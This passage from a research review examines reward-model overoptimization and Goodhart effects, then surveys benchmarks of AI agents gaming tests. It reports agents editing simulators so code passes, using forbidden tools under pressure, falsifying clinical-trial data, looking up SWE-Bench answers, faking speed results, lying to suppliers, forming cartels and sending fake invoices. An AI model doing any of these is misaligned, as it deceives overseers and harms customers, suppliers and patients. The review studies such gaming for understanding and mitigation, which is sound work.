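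The peak here comes from running out of room, while the school in the earlier two-activity model peaked because its gaming grew faster than its improvement. Karwowski and colleagues looked for peaks in thousands of small simulated worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge. True reward eventually dropped in 19.3% of their experiments. They made the proxies by blending randomly chosen reward functions, so this percentage is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail.

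### When a strong optimizer does worse than nothing

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a very capable system would leave its designer worse off than a system that did nothing. They study fixed proxies that reward only outcomes. In their example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent acting at random would be harmless because nobody would accept its code.

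Their main theorem is that a safe proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's wishes. Here p is the largest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. D depends on how much better the result must be than the result of optimizing a random proxy. If optimizing a random proxy gives a value of about 0.01 and safety requires at least 0.5, D is about 2.3 bits. A safe proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits if p is one in a million, and at least 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion.

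The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones, which is clearly too strict. Marklund and colleagues reply that grouping similar outcomes would not help much, because a whole group would be about as hard to reach as any of its members. This seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the power stays on", which a capable agent could nearly always bring about. But outcomes in that group could still differ greatly in value, so the designer would have to describe them in more detail. The size of the problem depends on how well a proxy generalizes from its training examples, which the theorem does not address.

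They also prove that a proxy containing very little information can still be useful if the optimizer is weak enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' curves, where limited optimization against a poor proxy still improved the answers.

### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data behind a proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

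√min(log M, K).

The best of m draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others, so a system that relies on them can't do better than picking the best of those 2M, which limits its gain to roughly √(2 log M) standard deviations. Separately, a system that moves K nats from its starting point can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller of the two limits applies.

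Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises log M from 6.9 to 13.8, so the gain the data can support rises only 1.4-fold. Doubling the gain supported by a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. With a thousand comparisons, moving much further than 7 nats adds no further gain, and best-of-n sampling reaches that distance with about 2,700 answers. If only a fraction of the comparisons are relevant to a given question, the limit is lower still.

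This argument explains why true quality stops rising but not why it falls. In the proof, the proxy is the expected true quality given the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers average true quality, so the gain levels off. A fall therefore means that the proxy is a worse estimate than its data allow, for instance because it confidently scores answers unlike any in those data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, but log M explained 99.0%. M itself explained 57%. Under log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would double the gain. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted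 significantly better than log M. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the actual ratio need not be exactly 1.4.

The pattern also held when noise in the gold model's choices changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or actual reinforcement learning. In place of reinforcement learning, they used a calculation that reweights sampled answers. Their experiments are also mainly about data, so they support the log M part of the law better than the K part.

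### Changing weights, selecting answers and rewriting prompts

An engineer can also raise a score by rewriting the *prompt*, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with every question. Wahi compares this with selecting among answers and with changing the model's *weights*, which is what reinforcement learning does. In one working system, a new prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change, so practically all of the gain was gaming.

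A method that moves a system less can exploit a proxy more than one that moves it further. Wahi shows this with an example of three equally likely answers, all worthless. The proxy scores the second answer 1 and the others 0. One method can move the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, a divergence of 0.28 nats, which makes the overrated second answer rarer. Another can move them only to 33%, 40% and 27%, a divergence of 0.013 nats, but it exploits the proxy more because it makes that answer more common.

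Limiting the distance from the starting point still gives a weak guarantee about the proxy's average error. If the errors all lie within a range of width w, a move of a given KL divergence changes their average by at most w√(KL/2). With errors between −0.1 and 0.1, a move of 0.02 nats can add at most 0.02 to the average overestimate. The guarantee doesn't cover limits on prompt length, because a single new line can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal.

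The methods also differ in how easy gaming is to spot. Anyone can notice a copied answer in a prompt, but a change spread over billions of weights is very hard to interpret. Selection can return only answers that the model already produces, so rare exploits require many samples. Wahi offers a framework without new experiments on language models and doesn't rank the methods by risk.

### Limiting the push and improving the proxy

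The proxy score keeps rising after true quality peaks, so it can't be used to tell when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues developed a procedure that finds the best number of samples, but it needs some answers whose true quality is known. If an engineer has a few hundred such answers, this seems like a good use for them.

Karwowski and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop optimizing that requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true goal, but no measurement of true quality. In the example with accuracy and polish, the angle is 37°, so the rule stops the system once the proxy rises, per unit of distance, at less than sin 37°, or 60%, of the fastest possible rate. Swapping accuracy for polish raises the proxy at only 32% of the fastest rate, so the system stops as soon as the answer is full. The answer then has a true quality of 4, whereas one made up entirely of accuracy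 would have been worth 6. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true quality, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

A gentler option is *soft best-of-n*, which picks an answer at random but is more likely to pick one with a high score. It resembles the lender's flatter rule, since each extra point of the score counts for less. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test of this method on models that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, no single degree of softness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations, and the benefit was modest.

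Other remedies improve the proxy itself. An *ensemble* combines several reward models, so that an answer has to score well with all of them. If three models give one answer scores of 9, 3 and 3 and another answer 4, 4 and 4, the first has the higher average but the second has the higher minimum. Ranking answers by their minimum score would avoid an answer that a single model overrates. This fails when the models share an error, such as overrating long answers. According to the title of a study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

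*Pessimism* means lowering the scores of answers the proxy is likely to be wrong about. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtracted its prediction error from the score. At 512 samples, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%, only 1.5 points below the new peak.

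On BigBench-Hard, accuracy at 512 samples was 11.0% with this correction and 1.7% without it. But it reached 22.1% when Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. The reward model was evidently lowering accuracy on these problems, and the correction recovered only part of the loss. Pessimism can also penalize excellent answers, since they may be unusual too.

Engineers can also refresh the proxy by collecting new comparisons on the optimized system's answers and training a new reward model. Suppose they cover the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning gives

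R = k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refreshing the proxy therefore adds βd log k to the gain, where k is the number of proxies used. With β = 0.3 and d = 7.4, using three proxies instead of one adds 2.4 to a gain of 2.2. Adding another 2.4 would take nine proxies in total. Refreshing doesn't change the α term, so the losses from ordinary noise stay the same.

In practice the benefits seem to run out sooner. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that, in simulations with a gold model, overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original system was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for optimization. Wang and colleagues add that a system and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots, which further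 rounds would not reveal.

### How KL distance compares with stakes

In one respect, a KL penalty works much like a bonus. Reinforcement learning with such a penalty looks for the behaviour that maximizes

b × (average proxy score) − KL,

where a smaller penalty means a larger b. The school in the earlier model made the same kind of choice, with b as its payment per point and the downsides of changing its behaviour in place of the divergence. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution with variance v, the best response raises the average score by bv and has a divergence of b²v/2. The cost is quadratic in the gain, and d rises in proportion to b. Doubling the payment would therefore double the distance. If true quality and error are also normal and independent, both of their contributions would double too, and gaming's share would stay the same.

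The KL penalty depends only on how rarely the starting system gave an answer, so a brilliant new proof is penalized as much as an equally rare trick. A teacher may be deterred from gaming by guilt or fear of exposure, which have no counterpart in the KL penalty. Higher stakes could therefore reduce gaming's share among people even where they would increase it in a machine.

KL distance also measures how far behaviour has changed, while stakes only give people a reason to change it. An engineer who samples 1,000 answers instead of 10 is certain to optimise the proxy harder, but raising the bonus a hundredfold in Enke and colleagues' study mostly failed to improve students' answers. The machine-learning curves show what can happen when people optimise a measure much harder, but not how large a bonus would make them do so.

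Reinforcement learning moves a system much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement. A system can also move a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy nor true quality. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike. Similarly, in schools, the rise in test scores may be a better guide to how hard teachers have pushed than the size of their bonus.

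## Whether pressure and capability make AI systems game more

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which carry out tasks by running programs, editing files and using other tools. Researchers can change the pressure on an agent by changing its instructions, for instance by adding a deadline or a performance target. They can vary capability by giving the same task to a stronger model. Capability is a form of optimizer strength, but pressure in the instructions is only loosely comparable to stakes, because a model loses nothing if it misses a target, whereas an employee may lose a bonus. Any effect of such instructions on the model's behaviour comes from how training shaped its responses to similar text.

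### Deadlines, threats and targets

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 979 simulated tasks in areas such as computer security and biology. Each task came with a permitted tool, a forbidden tool and a warning about the harm the forbidden one would do. The permitted tool always returned an error. An agent that hadn't used the forbidden tool then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about, for example, a deadline, money or its own replacement. The table shows how many tasks ended with the agent using the forbidden tool, for five of the 12 models. The last column shows a calculation of what repetition alone could produce.

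| Model | Before any pressure message | By the last message | If the chance never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | over 99% |

Across all 12 models, the average rose from 18.6% to 46.9%. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that pressure seriously weakens safety training. But the second figure is cumulative, so an agent that refused 11 times and then gave in counts as a failure. An agent with a 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool at each of 13 stages would use it at least once in about 47% of tasks (1 − 0.953¹³). GPT-4o's result is almost exactly the same, so it could have occurred even if the messages had no effect.

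If some tasks are more tempting than others, repetition alone would produce a figure even lower than the one in the last column. Only one of the 12 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, exceeds that column's figure, so it must have become more willing to use the forbidden tool as the session went on. But the repeated errors, rather than the pressure, could have caused this. A comparison group that received 12 neutral reminders would help separate the two explanations.

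Sehwag and colleagues also report that over 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a pressure message. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o gave up at about half of the stages, and giving up triggered the next message immediately.

The name of the forbidden tool also made a large difference. When the name sounded harmless, the average rate under full pressure rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, although the warning stayed the same. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, compared with a rise from 7.8% to 15.8% over the whole series of messages.

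Using a forbidden tool breaks a rule but doesn't necessarily game a measure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) studied gaming more directly. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has a target of 50 a day, but only 30 patients qualify and another 25 narrowly miss the medical cutoff. The model Minimax-M2.7 changed the test results of all 25 and described the changes as data corrections.

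Each scenario had two versions. The softer one described the target and why it mattered, while the stricter one told the agent it must reach the target. Across the 12 models, agents committed violations in 29% of the softer versions and 34% of the stricter ones. The rate rose from 56% to 69% for xAI's Grok-4.20 and from 27.5% to 45% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It fell from 25% to 17.5% for GPT-5.5, a difference of only three runs, and was zero in both versions for Claude Opus 4.7.

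This is a modest effect in the direction the amount claim predicts. But the two versions differ mainly in how firmly they demand the result, with little difference in what depends on it. The study also had no version without a target, so it can't show how many violations the targets caused. Four language models judged the runs, and no human checked their verdicts.

The setting mattered more than the wording. Models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal, although both tasks involved checking experimental data against a statistical threshold. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to expect different risks and accountability in the two settings.

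### Training models to win an audience

Training changes a model more directly than a sentence about a target does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played an audience of 20 people and chose between pairs of messages. One method trained each model on the messages the audience preferred, and a second also used the audience's stated reasons. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful.

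The table gives the results of the second method. The first column shows how far the trained model exceeded 50%, the share of contests it would win if it had no advantage over its untrained version. The other columns show the percentage of messages that another AI model identified as misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
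|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou describe the increases in deception as disproportionate to the gains. In their abstract, they compare a 7.5% gain in engagement with a 188.6% rise in disinformation, both for Qwen on social media. The rise is so large partly because disinformation started at 1.7% of posts. The abstract also compares a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these two figures come from different training methods.

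Percentage points give a fairer comparison. Qwen's share of false posts rose by 3.1 points. That increase could explain at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained, or 42%, and only if every additional false post turned a certain defeat into a certain win. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives about 5%. The limit is rough, since false messages may also have become more persuasive. The rest of the gain isn't necessarily genuine improvement either. One trained model praised a watch case's "high-quality materials", which weren't mentioned in the product description, and this is closer to gaming than to better writing.

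The other training method raised Qwen's win rate on social media by 5.4 points and its share of false posts by 2.3 points, so the limit is again 42%. False posts therefore grew in proportion to wins across the two methods, as one would expect if gaming's share of the gain were constant. But this is only one model on one task, and the comparison is between two different training methods rather than one method applied at two strengths.

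People also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons. The gain in sales was therefore not just due to quirks of the simulated customers, but neither they nor the people could check a description against the actual product.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) adds some evidence about when gaming starts. In training that gave models a chance to cheat, two began cheating as their true reward levelled off and two others as it fell. This fits the earlier model of a school whose improvement gets harder faster than its gaming does. But the cheating could also have come first and stopped the improvement, because a model that has learned to collect the reward by cheating has little left to gain by solving the problem.

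### Early evidence on capability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed "proxy" rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their neural networks, how long they trained, and how precisely they could observe and act. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward, and in some cases true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold. In a traffic simulation, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Larger networks learned to hold cars back on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the waiting cars stuck.

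Gao and colleagues' curves, by contrast, peaked at about the same place whether the optimized language model was large or small. The two results may differ because weaker agents had not found the strategy of blocking the slip road, while both of Gao and colleagues' language models could probably already write the sort of answers the proxy overrated. If so, greater capability would increase gaming mainly when it makes a new strategy possible.

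Some later evidence fits this explanation. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten rounds of Wordle with a way to find the hidden answer. Models often needed several rounds to discover this method, and two of the five never used it. Li and colleagues compared the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss on the same 80 runs. Only the larger model misbehaved in ten runs, and only the smaller one did in four. The larger model more often read its tools' code and found settings it could exploit, whereas the smaller one simply ran the tools.

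The same comparison for Alibaba's Qwen models gave the opposite result, with the larger model doing worse in one run and better in 13. Across the 12 models in PropensityBench, the correlation between general capability and use of the forbidden tool was only about 0.10. The models are few and come from companies that train them differently, so this can't rule out an effect of capability, but it suggests that other differences between models matter more.

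Wang and colleagues predict that the kind of gaming will change as models become more capable. In their account, weaker models pad their answers or flatter the user, and stronger ones fabricate reasoning, exploit the evaluator's biases or alter the test itself. If so, a count of one trick could fall from one model to the next while gaming overall increased.

### Whether newer models game more

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that recent leading models were gaming its evaluations. OpenAI's o3 did so in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks, RE-Bench, but in only 0.7% on another, HCAST. Luo, Luu and colleagues quote these figures in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) and note that agents may have gamed RE-Bench more because they could see how it scored them. Since the same model was tested on both sets, the fortyfold difference must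 come from the tasks, not from capability. A trend across models could likewise come from a change in the tasks or the set-up.

Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 successful runs on five tests of AI agents. They counted a run as a violation only if the record showed a definite workaround, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. The most striking changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, where the accepted solution was sometimes still in the project's saved history. The last column below is the difference between the two before it.

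| Model | Tasks passed | Passed with a violation | Passed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) | 102 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 96 |

Gaming therefore rose steeply, then fell even more steeply. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often gamed tasks that an older model from the same company had passed without a violation, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain most of their gaming. They may have looked up answers because it was quicker. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, passes fell from 49 to 36, while passes without a violation rose from 13 to 32. The scores alone would make the newer model look worse at repairing software.

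Fable 5.1's lower violation rate isn't only due to passing fewer tasks, since Fable 5 committed violations on 24 of the 36 tasks that both models passed. However, agents in different groups may not have had the same access to the internet or the saved history, so some of the drop could reflect fewer opportunities for violations. A task also counted as a violation if any successful attempt at it was one, which raises the rate for models with more attempts. Language models judged the attempts, although their verdicts matched the human verdict in all 31 sample cases where two human reviewers agreed.

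The trend also differs between tests. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the rate rose from 1.3% for GPT-5.5 to 12.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol. It also rose from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1, but that difference is a single task.

Li and colleagues ran their scenarios on nine pairs of older and newer models. Violations increased in four pairs and decreased in five. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases:

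| Model family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (4.1 to 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT (5.1 to 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini Pro (3.0 to 3.1) | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus (4.5 to 4.7) | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 committed violations on 24% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks but none in these scenarios. Training may have discouraged altering patients' records much more than looking up an existing solution, because altering records is obviously wrong and looking up solutions is closer to what programmers do every day. A low rate on one test is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

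Training against gaming is a plausible explanation for the latest falls, since greater capability alone gives a model no obvious reason to stop using a shortcut. Developers have started to remove the rewards for gaming. Luo and colleagues describe how the makers of the MiMo-V2.6 model used a dedicated agent to search training tasks for leaks, and how the Chinese company DeepSeek restricted access to files and networks after its agents searched for answers during training. But neither example shows what changed in Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Testing the explanation would require comparing two versions of one model, differing only in whether their training discouraged gaming, on tasks with the same opportunities to game.

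### Genuine work by stronger models

Most of these studies count violations but don't measure how much honest work the same agents did. They can therefore test whether pressure and capability increase the amount of gaming, but not whether gaming grows relative to honest work. A few studies come closer to measuring both.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an entire operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Zhao and colleagues measure gaming by the gap between the scores on the two sets of tests. Every model scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but stronger models scored higher on the hidden ones, so their gap was smaller.

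This is good evidence that stronger models do more genuine work, but weaker evidence that they game less. Visible scores are near 100%, so the gap is practically the same as the failure rate on the hidden tests, and an agent that tried to connect the features and failed gets the same gap as one that ignored the problem. Some gaming was unmistakable, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a stored list of answers to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues found that giving agents more steps to improve their software did not reliably close the gap, and that in several settings the worst cases grew.

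Longer projects had larger gaps. The gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the software. A stronger model that takes on longer projects could therefore have a larger gap than a weaker one that does only short ones, even if it does better on any given project.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports successful work and gaming separately. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.2%, and neither gamed any. GPT-4o completed 79.5% and gamed 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good answers, gamed the most, at 13.9%. The models that completed the most tasks gamed the least, but most of the models' gaming rates differed by only a fraction of a percentage point.

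In *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), agents had two hours to make a language model run as fast as possible while keeping its accuracy. The best agent made it 8.08 times as fast on average as a slow starting version, while an automatic search through documented settings made it 11.53 times as fast. Of 180 runs, 117 passed every check and 11 broke the rules. In one of the 11, an agent running GPT-5.3 Codex interfered with the measurement and reported a speed of 118 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) a second, which is physically impossible on that equipment. It still passed the accuracy check with 122 correct answers out of 500, exactly the minimum required.

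Claimed speedups have no upper limit, so even rare gaming can account for most of the average gain. Suppose 179 agents honestly make a program eight times as fast and one falsely claims to have made it a million times as fast. Fewer than 1% of the agents have gamed, but the average claimed speedup is over 5,500-fold, and nearly all of it comes from the one false claim.

The benchmark's different time limits also provide a small test of how results change with optimization pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved average speed-ups of 2.42, 3.37, 3.31 and 3.24 times with limits of one, two, four and eight hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, partly because longer runs more often ended in failure or rule-breaking. These declines are well within the margin of error, and the scoring counts every failed or flagged run as no improvement. The results are reasonable evidence that extra time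 stopped helping, but not that it made the agents' real work worse.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, kept two scores for agents moving around small grids. The agent received one score, and the other measured how well it did what the designer wanted. In one grid, the agent loses points for taking a forbidden shortcut only while a supervisor is present. In another, the agent can make tomatoes look watered without watering them.

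| Grid and model | Score the agent received | Score the designer cared about |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomatoes, GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Tomatoes, GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |

The newer model's gain was almost all real in the shortcut grid, but in the tomato grid it came entirely from gaming, even though the increase in capability was the same. Gaming had little room to increase in the shortcut grid because both models already took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

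Some of this gaming may have been misunderstanding, because Çağatan and Zhao did not tell the agents what the designer wanted. When they told one Qwen model to complete laps of a racecourse, its score on the designer's measure rose from −9 to 22. But a version that reasons at length before acting scored 48 without being told. Çağatan and Zhao also trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to maximize the visible score. This widened the gap between the visible score and the designer's measure, including in the larger models.

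Among people, greater ability can increase both genuine improvement and gaming. Frank and Obloj (2014), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital, Organizational Incentives, and Agency Costs*, studied managers at a retail bank. Managers with more skill and knowledge specific to that bank performed better, but they also gamed its incentive scheme more. A manager can use the same knowledge to serve customers and to work out which sales count towards the bonus, much as an agent that can read unfamiliar code can use that ability to repair a program and to find the weak points in its tests. A bank that hired only managers who never gamed might therefore turn away some of its best performers.

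## What this implies for organizations run by much stronger optimizers

AI systems that manage whole organizations might serve customers and game their measures at the same time, as Frank and Obloj's bank managers did, but on a much larger scale. The argument that gaming would win has five steps:

1. Investors, regulators and customers judge organizations by measures.
2. Organizations gain or lose a great deal when those measures change.
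3. AI managers push the measures harder than people do, and find more ways to raise them.
4. Ways of gaming grow faster than ways of improving or of measuring.
5. Measured success therefore rises while true quality stalls or falls.

### Measures, and what depends on them

Hardly anyone disputes that modern economies optimize what they measure, such as GDP and shareholder value. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which proposes new ways to judge AI and economies, starts from this claim. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) gives one reason people rely on incomplete measures. Investors believe responsible AI is good for business but can't appraise it, and consumers don't know which companies practise it. A chatbot that flatters its users can therefore raise a company's satisfaction scores while its answers become less reliable.

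Measures matter less where buyers can judge quality themselves, as when a customer tastes the coffee at an AI-run café. They matter more for something like a safety certificate, because the buyer has to trust the paperwork.

The second step is true of many schools, hospitals and chief executives. But New York's teachers didn't inflate more scores when officials added staff bonuses, so stakes seem to matter only if they affect whoever can change the number. An AI manager owns no shares and has no career, but its owners' stakes can still affect it. Owners can tell it to maximize profit, developers can train it to do so, and owners will tend to replace it with any system that reports better results. Replacement favors gaming even if no system cares about money, because a system that inflates its results will look best. Instructions alone may have little effect, since stricter demands raised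 violations only slightly in Li and colleagues' scenarios.

### How well AI runs businesses now

Companies are already putting AI in charge of businesses. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) describes Skyfall AI, a start-up that plans to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run businesses, has opened shops and cafés with no human decision-makers. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent acts as chief executive, other agents handle purchasing, customers and logistics, and people do the physical work. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

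A Stockholm café run by an AI agent has had poor financial results. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 in roughly its first month, while the agent spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that went to set-up costs, but the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees.

In a newer trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three AI models each invented and ran five real businesses with $1,000 per business, and all 15 businesses lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

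| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The model that came first made no sales and won by losing less money than the others. A model that spent nothing would have beaten it. The smaller losses were real, so this wasn't gaming, but profit over 77 hours is clearly a bad guide to which model could build a business.

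*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Today's AI is therefore probably a weaker optimizer than a competent person when running a whole business, so the third step is a forecast, though a reasonable one. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The best score has risen by about $822 a month as companies released new models, and it now exceeds $15,500. At that pace, it would double in about 19 months.

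Agents that are bad at business can still find ways to cheat. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and $12,431 in fake invoices, and earned nothing. Most of the invoices came from Qwen 3.8, which billed strangers for work it hadn't done. The experimenters voided the invoices at once, so nobody knows how many people would have paid.

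An earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, gave one agent a working phone app and 24 hours to grow the business. The agent made several legitimate improvements to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue. Both results resemble the earlier model in which improvement has a fixed cost, because an agent that hasn't found anything people want to buy can't yet earn money honestly but can send an invoice immediately.

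### Profit and honesty in a simulated business

Vending-Bench gives some evidence on whether gaming grows faster than real business skill. Each model is told that only its final bank balance counts. The table combines the scores with the conduct that Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports. The scores come from solo runs, but the price cartels formed in a separate "arena" version, where models compete at one location.

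| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, never colluded |
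| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices |

The best and worst earners in this table were both honest with suppliers, so a high score doesn't require lying. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Comparing models from one company gives weaker evidence that honesty lowers earnings than it first appears to. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model dropped its predecessor's deceptive tactics and earned less. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and also earned less than Opus 5, but its lower score comes from solo runs, where it had no rivals to collude with, so giving up cartels can't explain it.

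Individual lies sometimes work. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price, which cut the cost of each soda by 26%. The savings are real money for the owner, and the bank balance is accurate. But if true quality means what a business adds for everyone, the lie was gaming, because the supplier lost what the business gained. A measure can therefore serve the owner well and still mislead a government that wants productive firms.

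Competition might not favor either kind of manager. A simulated year costs $810 in computing fees with Astra, the honest model, and $104 with Sol. After those fees, Astra's lead shrinks from $1,087 to $381, well within the margin of error.

### How much faster gaming has to grow

We can make the fourth step precise with the earlier model of a school, in which improvement gets harder faster than gaming does. In that model, improvement is e = √b and gaming is g = b/4, where b is the stakes. Each point of gaming does a point of damage, so true value is e − g, which peaks at 1 when b = 4.

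Suppose an AI manager can find s times as many points of each kind at any given cost per point, much as if the school had s equally good staffs. Then e = s√b and g = sb/4. True value is s(√b − b/4), so the best stakes are still 4 and the peak value is s. An AI that is twice as good at both activities doubles true value.

If gaming ability doubles and nothing else changes, true value is √b − b/2, the best stakes fall to 1, and the peak value halves. The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, since greater ability alone is beneficial. But gaming may have to grow much faster, as this table shows.

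| Improvement ability | Gaming ability | Measure at b = 4 | True value at b = 4 | Best stakes | True value at best stakes |
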